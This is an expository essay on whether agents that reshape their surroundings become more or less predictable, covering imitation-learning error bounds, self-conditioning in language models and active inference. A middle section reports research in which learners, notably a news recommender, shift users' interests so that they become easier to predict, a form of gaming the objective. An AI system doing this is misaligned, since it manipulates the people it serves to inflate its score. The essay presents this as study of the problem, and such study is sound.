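# Whether environment-shaping makes capable agents more or less predictable

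## The question and three meanings of "predictable"

Environment-shaping is any lasting change, intended or not, that an agent makes to its surroundings. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including animals, people and some computer programs. Earthworms shape their environment by altering the chemistry of the soil they live in. A recommendation system does so when it keeps supplying one kind of article and this changes what its readers want to read. A capable agent can make larger, longer-lasting or more far-reaching changes.

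Agents also rely heavily on what they have already learned, so how a capable agent changes its environment may affect how predictable it is. It may end up in a world that its learning does not fit, or it may arrange the world so that its learning fits better than before. Serious work supports each possibility.

### Two views of what influence does

On the mismatch view, an agent learned what it knows in a limited range of situations, and a weak agent mostly stays within that range because it can do little to leave it. An agent with more influence can bring about situations that neither it nor any similar agent has met, even without trying to, since the changes can accumulate as by-products of whatever it is doing. Each change also affects which situations come next, so a mistake in an unfamiliar situation can lead to even less familiar ones. More influence therefore leads to more new situations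 where the agent's habits do not work and nobody can be sure what it will do.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term in its title for the phenomenon behind this argument, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A plainer name is "self-induced distribution shift", meaning a change in the situations an agent meets that is caused by its own actions. Machine-learning methods commonly assume that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and a system whose outputs affect what it sees next breaks that assumption.

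On the control view, the same influence should have the opposite effect. An agent whose predictions fail can revise them or change the world until they come true. The more power it has over the world, the easier the second option becomes. A capable agent should therefore end up in surroundings that rarely surprise it.

Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, express this in terms of active inference, a theory in which agents keep low a quantity called free energy, which bounds how unexpected their observations are. They describe a range of cases, from a malleable agent that learns in a rigid environment to a rigid agent whose environment comes to match its expectations. They call the second case niche construction, a term from biology.

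The views differ over whether an agent's changes move its surroundings towards the conditions that suit its habits or away from them, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same answer for every agent. The disagreement can't be over whether the changes are deliberate, because accidental changes can help too. In simulations that Bruineberg and colleagues ran, an agent wears an open path through a maze by going the same way again and again, although its model doesn't represent the effect of its steps on the maze.

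Nobody has presented this as a single debate, so a reader has to assemble the two sides from machine learning, active inference, cognitive science, evolutionary biology and control theory, fields that seldom cite one another. For example, Bruineberg and colleagues cite no machine-learning work on distribution shift. Krueger and colleagues review related work on recommendation, the incentives of AI systems and algorithms that tune other algorithms, but do not mention niche construction.

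But each paper also contains a case that supports the other side. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its audience until the audience is easier to predict. The second method is the mechanism behind the control view, even though the paper is about distribution shift. Krueger and colleagues regard it as a form of cheating in many settings, including news recommendation. One of the agents that Bruineberg and colleagues simulated, a fast learner in a maze that is easy to change, continues to expect mild surprise because it keeps changing what it is trying to predict.

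### Learned heuristics and Simon's scissors

Both views depend on a fact about learned heuristics, which are rules or habits that an agent acquired from past experience and applies without working the problem out afresh. Reaching for the light switch in a dark hallway is an example. Psychologists have studied others that are easier to write down. *Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer) describes the recognition heuristic, in which people guess that a tennis player whose name they know will beat one whose name they don't. The pooled name recognition of tennis novices correctly predicted the winner in 72% of men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for the Wimbledon experts' ratings.

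The rule works without any knowledge of tennis because people talk about winners more than losers, so having heard of a player is evidence that the player is good. The same rule works well for guessing which of two cities is larger, but not when one of them is Chernobyl, which people have heard of for a reason unrelated to its size. Few people apply the rule when they know this, but that check depends on their knowledge, and many habits have no such check.

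Mismatch occurs when an agent uses a heuristic in an environment that differs, in ways that matter, from the one in which the agent acquired it. Biologists apply the word to traits that natural selection fitted to an earlier environment. Which differences matter depends on the heuristic. Take The Best, another rule that Todd and Gigerenzer discuss, checks cues in order of reliability and decides on the first one that separates the options. It can beat methods that weigh all the evidence if a few cues are far more informative than the rest, but it does comparatively badly if all the cues are about equally useful. Someone could apply the rule flawlessly in both settings and make good decisions only in the one with a few strong cues.

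Herbert Simon, who argued that real decision makers work within limits on what they can know and compute, illustrated this dependence in 1990 by comparing the sources of rational behaviour to the two blades of a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task environment, meaning the parts of the surroundings that matter to the task, and the other is the actor's computational capability. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, take the point to be that the blades must fit each other, so a strategy is rational or irrational only with respect to a particular environment.

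Simon had tied rationality to the environment long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes his 1955 description of behaviour that suits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, in the kinds of environments where they exist. He did not always use the scissors metaphor to make the same point, and Petracca's *A double-edged metaphor* identifies three versions of bounded rationality in his work: one adaptive, one driven by cognition and one driven by the environment.

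Simon and Allen Newell had already used the scissors comparison in 1972, in a passage about prediction that *The Functional Task Environment* (Gray, Neth and Schoelles, 2006) reproduces. Newell and Simon argued that a theory of problem solving cannot predict behaviour unless it analyses both the task environment and the limits on a person's adaptation to it. By the same reasoning, studying an agent alone is not enough to predict what it will do.

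This tradition usually treats the environment as fixed. Todd and Gigerenzer allow that the outer limits may be "more or less immutable" from the actor's standpoint, while evolution and development fit the mind to them. That assumption is fair for someone guessing tennis results, but it doesn't hold when agents shape their environment. Todd and Gigerenzer give an example in their other paper. People like to move to big cities, so big cities grow bigger, leaving a few giants and a great many small towns. A simple heuristic can then exploit the fact that most towns are small. People using simple rules have thus produced, without planning to, a pattern that suits simple rules. Todd and Gigerenzer call this a "coadapting loop between mind and world". The example does not show whether such loops are usually helpful.

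### A cook in two kitchens

A cook who has worked in the same kitchen for ten years reaches for the salt without looking. She turns the back burner down to two because it runs hot. In a stranger's kitchen, she reaches for the same spot and gets sugar, and a burner set to two barely warms the pan. The tiles are a different colour too, but that doesn't matter because none of her habits depends on them. She knows as much about cooking as before, but her habits no longer fit the kitchen.

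The loss is large enough to measure. In *Environmental effects in the performance of daily tasks of healthy adults*, Geusgens, van Heugten and colleagues watched thirty healthy adults carry out two daily tasks in two settings. In the unfamiliar kitchen, both tasks took significantly longer and participants scored lower on process skills, roughly how well they organised the work as they went. Mistakes in household tasks are usually easy to correct, so the study is decent evidence that mismatch impairs performance but poor evidence of how much harm it would do where a mistake causes lasting damage.

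If the cook stays for a month, she can learn where the stranger keeps things or move the salt. She will probably do some of both. Whether that makes her more predictable depends on which of three meanings of "predictable" we use.

### Predictable to whom, and in what respect

One meaning concerns the world as the agent meets it. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to an observation:

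$$\text{surprisal}(o) = -\ln P(o)$$

Suppose the cook's habits amount to a 95% expectation of finding salt to the left of the stove. Finding it there has a surprisal of about 0.05. All other outcomes share the remaining 5%, so each has a surprisal of at least 3. The world is predictable to her if her average surprisal stays low. The average can be low even when things go badly, for example when she is quite certain that the onions are about to burn and they do.

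A second meaning is that the agent's behaviour is stable, so it does much the same things this month as last month. Stable behaviour is easy to confuse with stable rules, but the same rule can produce different behaviour in different surroundings. Todd and Gigerenzer cite figures on which 28% of Americans were potential organ donors, against 99.9% of French people. They explain the difference by saying that most people in both countries follow the same rule, which is to stick with the default, and that the law made donation the default in France but not in most American states. An agent that changes its surroundings changes the input to its own rules, so it can behave quite differently next year without having learned anything.

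The third meaning is that an outside observer can forecast what the agent will do. Surprisal can measure this too, using the probabilities that the observer's model assigns to the agent's actions. The agent's model and the observer's model predict different things, so one can be good without the other being good.

The cook now takes over the stranger's kitchen and rearranges it to suit herself. She sets out the spices in the order she adds them and takes the labels off the jars, since she no longer reads them. She is hardly ever surprised, and she follows the same routine every evening. A visitor who offers to fetch the cumin cannot find it, and cannot guess from watching her what she will reach for next. Her environment is predictable to her and her behaviour is stable, but the visitor cannot predict what she will do.

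Gray and colleagues report a real example from a study by Alex Kirlik, in which experienced short-order cooks used the position and order of the steaks on the grill to keep track of how done each one was. Doneness is hard to see, but the layout shows it to someone who knows the code. Anyone else sees only a cook moving steaks about. Gray and colleagues say that people will alter the task environment to save themselves mental work when they get the chance, and they count this habit among the reasons why goal-directed behaviour is hard to predict. They distinguish the physical task environment from the functional one, which emerges when a particular person pursues a particular goal in the physical one. The visitor can see the whole physical kitchen but not the functional one.

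There are other cases where the cook is predictable in one sense but not another. On her first day in the stranger's kitchen, a friend who knows both rooms could have predicted what happened with the sugar, even though it surprised her. In a shared flat where other people keep moving things, she might reach to the left of the stove every night and be wrong each time, so her behaviour would be stable but she would keep being surprised. If she cooks whatever is cheapest at the market, her behaviour changes daily, but anyone with the price list can predict what she will cook.

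The forecast also depends on who is making it. An assistant who has worked beside the cook for a year can follow the unlabelled jars. So the claim that "an outside observer can predict her" is incomplete unless it specifies which observer, and how much access and practice that observer has.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two views comes from confusing these meanings. The control view, in its usual form, is about the agent's own surprisal, while people who worry about mismatch often care more about whether behaviour will stay the same or whether an outside observer can foresee a change. Both views can therefore be right about the same cook. They conflict only where they make opposite claims about the same kind of predictability, for the same agent, over the same period.

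### Surprise now, calm later, and the reverse

The same change can first raise surprise and then lower it, so time needs separate treatment. The evening after the cook moves the salt, she will reach for the old place and find nothing, but a week later she benefits from the move. The simulations of Bruineberg and colleagues show this pattern. Over 32 passes through the maze, the fit between agent and environment got worse in the first few passes, while the agent's model caught up with changes in the maze, and then levelled off. Someone who stopped the simulation early would have found support for the mismatch view.

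Whether behaviour looks stable depends just as much on how long it is observed. Gray and colleagues describe an analysis by Agre and Shrager of one person copying pages from a book for four minutes. She took about 53 seconds over the first pair of pages and about 22 over the last, partly because she changed how she handled the book and the copier. Those changes left her hands and the copier in new positions, which prompted further changes. Four minutes of data would show her behaviour still changing, but after a hundred books it would presumably look like a fixed routine.

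The order can also be reversed. The cook with the unlabelled jars may have a year of calm evenings. Then she falls ill, her brother puts the shopping away, and she comes back to forty identical jars in an arrangement she doesn't recognize. With labels this would have been only a nuisance, but she had taken them off because she hadn't needed them for a year.

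## How an agent's own actions lead it into unfamiliar situations

The best-studied case of an agent whose actions lead it into unfamiliar situations comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. The program learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Bagnell (2015) calls Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on autonomous driving seminal in the field. Pomerleau drove a vehicle named NavLab, collected pairs of coarse camera images and steering angles, and trained a simple neural network to predict the angle from the image.

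Suppose such a network steers slightly too far left on a bend. The car is now nearer the verge than the teacher usually drove, so the camera shows a view that is rare in the recordings. The network is less accurate on rare views, so its next steering angle is more likely to be wrong too. Another error in the same direction takes the car somewhere the teacher never went. The recordings contain no example of how to get back, because a competent driver seldom needs to. A more careful teacher makes this worse, because their recordings contain even fewer views from the verge.

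The network could still score very well on new recordings of the teacher's driving. Those recordings show situations that the teacher's choices led to, rather than the ones the network's own choices would lead to on the road.

### How much a small error can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in this way, and derived a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for a task of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the teacher's policy $\pi^*$ produces, its expected total cost $J$ satisfies

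$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

A short argument gives the same formula. The learner makes $T\varepsilon$ errors on average along the teacher's route, so its chance of ever leaving the route is at most $T\varepsilon$. Once off the route, it may incur the maximum loss of 1 at every step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying these two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound on expected extra loss is 100, compared with an expected extra loss of 1 if errors did not lead to further errors. But 100 is also the largest loss any policy could incur over 100 steps, so the bound is uninformative at these values. It is more informative for accurate learners. At an error rate of 0.01%, the bound is 1, compared with 0.01 if errors did not lead to further errors.

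The same 1% error rate on the teacher's route can lead to different losses, depending on when the errors happen and what follows them. The extra loss reaches 100 if the learner always errs on the first step, would never have erred later on the route, and cannot return to it. If the risk is an even 1% per step and one error ruins the rest of the task, the expected loss is about 37. Ross and colleagues also quote a formula from an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With the same values, the formula gives about 29 mistakes. It fits a process in which an error persists until another error happens to cancel it.

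Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the surroundings. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the learner produces. On a wide, empty road, a teacher who took the wheel would soon return the car to its lane, so $u$ is small. On a mountain road without a barrier, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

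### Teaching the agent in the places it reaches

An obvious solution is to collect training examples in the situations that the learner gets itself into. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, does this. The learner first trains on the teacher's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the teacher labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The learner retrains on all the examples collected so far, then repeats the cycle. In early rounds the teacher can make some of the decisions, so that the learner spends less time in situations that a better policy would never reach.

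In the driving example, the car would drift towards the verge, the teacher would mark the right steering angle for each view, and the next network would have examples of how to steer back. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost that grows linearly with the task's length, provided mistakes are recoverable in the sense above. They report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

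So the original argument applies mainly to an agent that stops learning once it starts acting. But DAgger needs a teacher who stays available and who knows what to do in situations she would never have got into herself. The learner must also be able to represent a policy that imitates her well across all the collected examples, which is harder when the examples are more varied. DAgger's analysis also assumes that the world keeps working the same way. A car that drifts doesn't change the road, so an example of steering back from the verge remains just as useful in later rounds of training. If an agent makes lasting changes to its surroundings, its older examples may become outdated.

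### Slower and faster growth

Interactive teaching may not always be necessary. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, returned to plain copying from recordings and asked whether the quadratic penalty is inherent to it. In their analysis the learner minimises the log loss, which is the average surprisal of the teacher's actions under the learner's policy. Suppose that the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner applies one rule throughout the task, and that the teacher's policy is among the candidates. The expected extra cost is then at most a constant multiple of

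$$\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. The growth is now linear in $T$. If the total reward for the task stays on a fixed scale, however long the task is, then length drops out of the bound altogether.

Foster and colleagues remove one factor of $T$ by directly bounding the chance that the learner leaves the teacher's route at any point in the run. The older argument bounds the error per step, multiplies by $T$ to get the chance of leaving the route, and multiplies by $T$ again to account for the reward lost while off it. The quadratic growth returns if the learner must learn a separate rule for every step, because a longer task then contains more to learn. It can also return if the teacher acts partly at random, unless the situation satisfies a condition similar to recoverability. In experiments with a simulated walking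 robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and teacher once the rewards were on a common scale.

The problem is worse for actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. A program can match its teacher exactly when it chooses from a short list of actions, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some systems the error in use exceeds the error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10% at each step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

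An imitator's small errors can grow even in stable systems, where disturbances die away without intervention. The proof uses a pair of such systems, each with its own teacher. Each teacher's corrections keep her own system steady but would destabilize the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor copy of either teacher. Any corrections the learner adopts amplify deviations in one of the two systems. In a simulation that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be hard, doing nothing and acting at random both did better in the end than every learned policy they tried.

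These are worst cases for fairly simple policies, and practical remedies exist. Plain copying works if the demonstrations are varied enough, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can also avoid exponential growth in errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse both remedies and find that the conditions under which each prevents exponential growth depend on the stability of the system. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that only watches the teacher can avoid exponential growth. Still, exponential growth is possible but hardly the normal result of copying. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the task.

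To predict whether an agent will end up in unfamiliar situations, we need to know how the environment responds to its errors and whether the agent keeps learning. Knowing that it errs 1% of the time and that its actions affect what it encounters next is not enough.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A different failure affects agents made from predictive models. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess if someone makes the moves it predicts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* why such agents can fail even when the predictions are as good as the data allow.

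Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader who knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, using information that isn't in the data. Her record shows only that she sometimes buys, sometimes sells and always makes a profit. A model trained on this record and left to trade in her place will buy or sell at random, since it lacks her information. It will still predict a profit every time, because it wrongly treats its own purchases as evidence that the price is about to rise, as hers were. Following earlier work by Ortega and colleagues, they call this an auto-suggestive delusion. Similarly, a language model might guess at random that a paper's author is called Maxwell. Because the model predicts what comes next from text that now includes this guess, it may go on to treat Maxwell's authorship as established.

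A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the problem is what the data leave out. Retraining the model on its own trades does help, because the new record contains losses as well as profits. The retrained model gives a profit a probability of only one half. It still can't predict which way the price will move, so it trades no better than before, but the surprisal of a loss falls from infinity, when the model gave losses zero probability, to about 0.69.

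Douglas and colleagues describe a related mistake in which a model wrongly predicts its own later actions. In a simple card game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. A model trained on random players correctly learns that two thirds of the winners opened with a heart, because few of those who opened with a diamond went on to choose two more. When someone uses the model to play like a winner, it opens with a heart two times in three, even though it would have followed a diamond with two more diamonds. Repeatedly retraining it on its own games raises its chance of opening with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and then to 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in the limit, such retraining leads to the best policy in their setting, where the rules of the game do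 not change.

### Errors that stay in the conversation

Experiments on language models have also directly measured how errors lead to further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the dictionary and complete instructions, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge.

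All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have had a better than 50% chance of completing 68. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy fell over successive turns.

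Later turns follow both a longer text and more mistakes, so either could have caused that fall. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, which is an effect of length. It fell further with each increase in the share of planted errors. Because the experimenters chose the errors, differences in difficulty between runs cannot explain this result. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

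Models are more likely to make mistakes when their input contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a long run of wrong sums is another wrong sum. A conversation is a small environment that the model helps to build, because everything it writes, including a wrong total, stays there and becomes part of its later input.

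The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Keeping only the most recent turns also helped ordinary models, but this works only if the task doesn't need anything from the deleted turns. Telling models to check their previous work had mixed results, partly because the checks used up space and contained errors.

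It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. They concede that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it, not because it made the mistake before. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about the models of that time.

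### Learners that gain from the shift

A learner can also change the thing it predicts, whereas the drifting car leaves the road as it was. Krueger and colleagues recount a medical example in which patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk from pneumonia. The prediction fitted the data because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. If doctors had relied on the prediction and treated them less aggressively, they would have removed the care that made it true, so using the model would have created the mismatch that made it fail.

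Krueger and colleagues then designed two small tests in which the learner benefits from the change. In each test, the learner can do well in the intended way, or it can give up some performance now to make the future easier. A learner that responds only to its current score should ignore the second option.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each in any single round is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The larger prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error each time, so it reduces error in the long run only if it removes more variance than that, and it never reduces error within a single round.

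The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but an agent that always defects averages −1/2 point per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to give no weight to future rewards, so they expected the agent to defect.

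Ordinary learning algorithms behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often took the action that lowered their immediate reward but improved their future inputs, and shorter intervals between replacements made this more likely. Learners that happened to have made their own surroundings easier tended to have better scores at the next comparison, so the procedure copied them, even though no individual learner planned ahead.

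The failure also occurred without selection among learners. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, again with no weight on future rewards. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, which made cooperating look better than it was in any single round. Krueger and colleagues had to choose special starting conditions to get this result, so it shows that the failure is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

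They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in articles of that type, and their chance of returning depended on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks, with or without population-based training, in 20 trials per condition.

Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and quicker to learn. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. Krueger and colleagues had built this shift into the simulation, so their finding was that changing the training procedure could make it larger, even when they scored the recommender the same way.

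The recommender's inputs at the end were very different from those at the start, but it predicted them better. A self-induced distribution shift can therefore be large without producing a mismatch between a learner and its inputs. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only at accuracies above 60%, and caused less below that level. Greater accuracy could have caused the extra shift or resulted from it, since the recommender could become more accurate by changing its audience. The result therefore doesn't establish that only capable learners can make their surroundings suit them.

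Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its environment easier for the future, whichever learner came next would benefit. This mostly removed the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests but had no significant effect on the shift in the recommender. They think the method is unsuitable for the recommender because the copies diverge, and the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another.

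### Whether influence outruns relearning

For the mismatch view to hold, then, it isn't enough that agents shift their own inputs. An agent with more influence must also make its situations unfamiliar faster than it learns to handle them. Some simple bookkeeping makes the requirement precise. Suppose that each month an agent's actions turn a share $s$ of its familiar situations into unfamiliar ones, while learning makes a share $r$ of its unfamiliar situations familiar. The unfamiliar share of all its situations settles at

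$$\frac{s}{s+r}$$

If $s$ is 5% and $r$ is 20%, a fifth of the agent's situations are unfamiliar. Doubling the agent's influence, so that $s$ is 10%, raises this share to a third. If the agent also learns twice as fast, so that $r$ is 40%, the share returns to a fifth. More influence therefore raises the share only if $s$ grows by a larger factor than $r$, and capable agents are usually better at learning too. They may also be better at undoing their mistakes, and so recover from situations where a less capable agent would get stuck.

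Learning could still fall behind. DAgger depends on a teacher, and nobody can teach an agent what to do in circumstances that no one has met. The agent would have to learn from consequences, which may take years to appear. Some actions also leave the agent no chance to learn from them, and an agent with more influence can probably take more of these actions.

None of the studies above increases an agent's influence while holding its speed of learning fixed. Krueger and colleagues come closest, because they varied how quickly their simulated users changed. They saw the same pattern of results only when the mix of users changed faster than the users' interests did. They conjecture that a change in interests forces the recommender to revise its predictions, so it can exploit such changes only if they are gradual. This suggests that the relative speeds matter, but they set the rate of change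 by hand, and a recommender in their simulation did not gain more power over its users by becoming more capable.

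## How active inference agents bring the world into line with their models

An agent in an unfamiliar situation can act on the world instead of relearning. Active inference is the most exact form of the control view because it treats learning and acting on the world as two ways to reduce a single quantity, variational free energy.

The theory starts from the fact that an animal could be in an enormous number of states, most of them fatal, yet we nearly always find it in the few that keep it alive. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of human body temperature, which stays close to 37 °C. A reading of 29 °C or 41 °C would be both very unusual and a sign of danger. To stay alive, an animal must therefore mostly avoid observations that are improbable for its kind, meaning those with high surprisal.

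### Free energy and how to lower it

An animal usually cannot work out the surprisal of an observation directly. It would have to consider every hidden state of the world that might have caused the observation and add up the probabilities, and a realistic model contains far too many. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal that the animal can compute. It depends on the animal's generative model, which gives a joint probability $P(o,s)$ to each observation $o$ and hidden state $s$, and on its current beliefs about the hidden state, $Q(s)$:

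$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\right]$$

Since $P(o,s) = P(s\mid o)\,P(o)$, this is the same as

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\right] - \ln P(o)$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the animal's beliefs are from the true posterior, the beliefs Bayes' rule would give it after this observation. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The remaining term is surprisal, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. In the full theory, $Q$ also covers the animal's plans and the parameters of its model.

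Suppose the cook in the stranger's kitchen thinks there is a 95% chance that the jar to the left of the stove holds salt and a 5% chance that it holds sugar. In her model, a pinch from a sugar jar has a 98% chance of tasting sweet, and a pinch from a salt jar has a 2% chance, because someone may have mixed up the spoons. The probability of a sweet taste is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 0.068, which gives a surprisal of 2.69 nats. If the pinch tastes sweet, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the jar holds sugar from 5% to 72%.

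| | Divergence | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes sweetness, keeps her old belief | 1.03 | 2.69 | 3.72 |
| Tastes sweetness, revises her belief | 0 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| Fetches the salt and tastes that | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Changing her mind removes the divergence, but the surprisal stays at 2.69 because she has already tasted the sugar. Bruineberg and colleagues stress that only action can lower surprisal itself, by changing what the agent observes. The last row shows how the salty taste scores under her original model.

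Suppose a woman expects two jars in a shared kitchen to be in each other's places. She can learn the layout, which changes the probabilities in her model, or swap the jars for good, which makes the old probabilities right again. Either way, she will be less surprised tomorrow, but only swapping the jars affects the other people who use the kitchen.

An agent can bring the world into line with its model only if the model is roughly right about the things that matter. A cook who wrongly thinks the salt is in the cellar can search there for a long time without lowering her surprisal. Bruineberg and colleagues relate this to Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

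### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference treats preferences as a kind of prediction, which explains why the cook would swap the jars instead of getting used to sugar. A person under a scalding shower can correctly infer that the water is too hot. But her model also gives a high probability to comfortable showers, so the heat is surprising even after she has explained it, and she reaches for the tap. Bruineberg and colleagues compare such an agent to a crooked scientist, who makes predictions and then interferes with the world to make them come true.

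In active inference, "surprise" means something both unexpected and undesirable, as Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) note in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*. A cook who rightly expects her onions to burn is therefore still surprised in this sense if her model gives good dinners a high probability. Low free energy implies both that the agent can foresee events and that they are going as it prefers, so it is not necessarily evidence that the world is predictable in the ordinary sense.

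The agent also needs a way to compare plans whose results it has not yet observed. It does this by estimating an expected free energy, $G$, for each plan $\pi$:

$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\left[H[P(o\mid s)]\right]$$

The divergence is the plan's risk, or how far the observations expected under the plan are from those the agent prefers, $P(o)$. The other term is ambiguity, or how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. Searching for salt in the dark is ambiguous, so the cook has a reason to turn on the light first, even if she doesn't otherwise care whether it is on. Each plan's probability is proportional to $e^{-G}$, so a plan is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose expected free energy is higher by 1.

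### The dark room

The dark room problem is an objection to the idea that agents try to avoid surprise. If they did, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing would happen in it to surprise them. The objection matters for environment-shaping as well as for theories of the brain. If it were sound, the control view would imply that powerful agents remove anything interesting from their surroundings, but people have not done this.

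Bruineberg and colleagues reply that people do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. Suppose a person's model assigns darkness a probability of one third, because she sleeps at night. Each moment in the dark then has a surprisal of 1.10, compared with 0.41 for each moment in the light. A dark room is therefore more surprising to her than a lit one, even though nothing in it changes.

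The reply succeeds, but it makes the theory's predictions depend mostly on the agent's preferences. If we know from an animal's biology what it expects, we can use the theory to predict which surroundings it will try to bring about. If we instead infer its expectations from its behaviour, anything it does will count as avoiding surprise. Murray-Smith and colleagues, who propose using the theory to design computer interfaces, accept that designers would have to specify an agent's preferences explicitly for the theory to serve this purpose.

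The reply also weakens one version of the control view. An agent that prefers variety will arrange for it, so low free energy does not require constant surroundings. An outsider who doesn't know the agent's preferences can't tell whether it will make its surroundings constant or varied.

### A maze that opens underfoot

Bruineberg and colleagues simulated an active inference agent that can alter its world, an 8 × 8 maze of open and closed squares. The agent starts at the bottom left and prefers to reach a target at the top left without stepping on closed squares. It always has accurate information about its location, but it can detect only whether the square it occupies is open. On each turn it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays put, and it plans only one move ahead. Each simulation consists of 32 passes through the maze, each lasting 16 moves.

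For each square in the maze, the agent counts how often it has found the square open and how often closed, and uses the proportions as its estimated probabilities. The maze has its own counts, which set the actual probability that a square will appear open. Each visit adds one to the agent's count for whatever it saw and one to the maze's count for "open", whatever the agent saw, so visiting a square makes it more likely to appear open in the future.

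The starting counts determine how quickly the agent and the maze change, because new visits outweigh a small count more easily than a large one. The fast learner starts with counts of 1/8. The slow learner starts with counts of 4 in the main text but 2 in the captions. In the main results, the malleable maze starts with counts of 1 and the rigid maze with counts of 16, although an earlier passage gives 1/8 and 1024.

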